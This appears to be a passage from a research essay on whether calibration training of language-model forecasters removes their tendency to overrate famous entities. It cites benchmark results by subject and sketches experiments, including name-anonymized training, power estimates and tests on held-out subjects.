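No published study appears to have trained a forecaster for calibration and then checked whether it still overrates famous entities. Some studies do split results in other ways. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on 150 prediction markets and reported the results by subject, difficulty and time left until the market closed. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 7% worse than the market's overall, but 29% better in sport and 61% worse in financial markets. These figures are rough because there were only 30 markets per subject, but they show that an average can hide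 large differences between types of question. Splitting the results by fame would only require a measure of how famous the entities in each question are.

A direct test could start with a few thousand resolved questions in which a named person, firm or team can succeed or fail. The events would have to occur after the model's pretraining data ends. Researchers would record each entity's page views for the year before the forecast, and a market probability where one exists. They would also need to record whether a "yes" is good for the entity, because otherwise a high probability that a famous executive will resign would count as a forecast in the executive's favor.

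Researchers could then train two copies of an open model with a reward based on the Brier score, one on the original questions and one on the same questions with the names replaced by labels. Both copies could learn general lessons, such as that most possible events discussed in the news don't happen, but only the first could easily learn how much to trust a famous name. For comparison, they would also rescale the original model's forecasts and calibrate them separately for each level of fame.

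The main result would be the gap in average residuals between famous and obscure entities on new questions, at the same market probability. If the forecasts were about as accurate as those of Turtel and colleagues' trained models, the researchers would need roughly 1,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. With Turtel and colleagues' 965 test questions, they could detect a gap of about 7 points if half the questions were about famous entities and half about obscure ones. But many of those questions, such as one on American consumer prices, aren't about a single entity.

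Measuring how much the training changed the gap would take far fewer questions. The outcomes are the same before and after training, so the change depends only on the forecasts and not on chance in individual events. Outcomes are still needed to tell whether the change was an improvement.

A test of whether calibration training removes popularity bias should include subjects that the model didn't train on. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the field's main needs. A correction for fame seems especially likely to fail when conditions change. A model trained on football might learn to lower its forecasts for famous teams, and then do the same for a famous election candidate who really is the favourite.

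Researchers could also vary how famous entities perform in the training questions. They could train one copy of the model on questions in which famous entities did worse than it had forecast, another on questions in which they did as well as forecast, and a third on questions in which they did better. If the training changes how the model uses fame, the three copies should give famous entities different chances on the same new questions. If their forecasts are about the same, the training may improve calibration in general without changing the bias.
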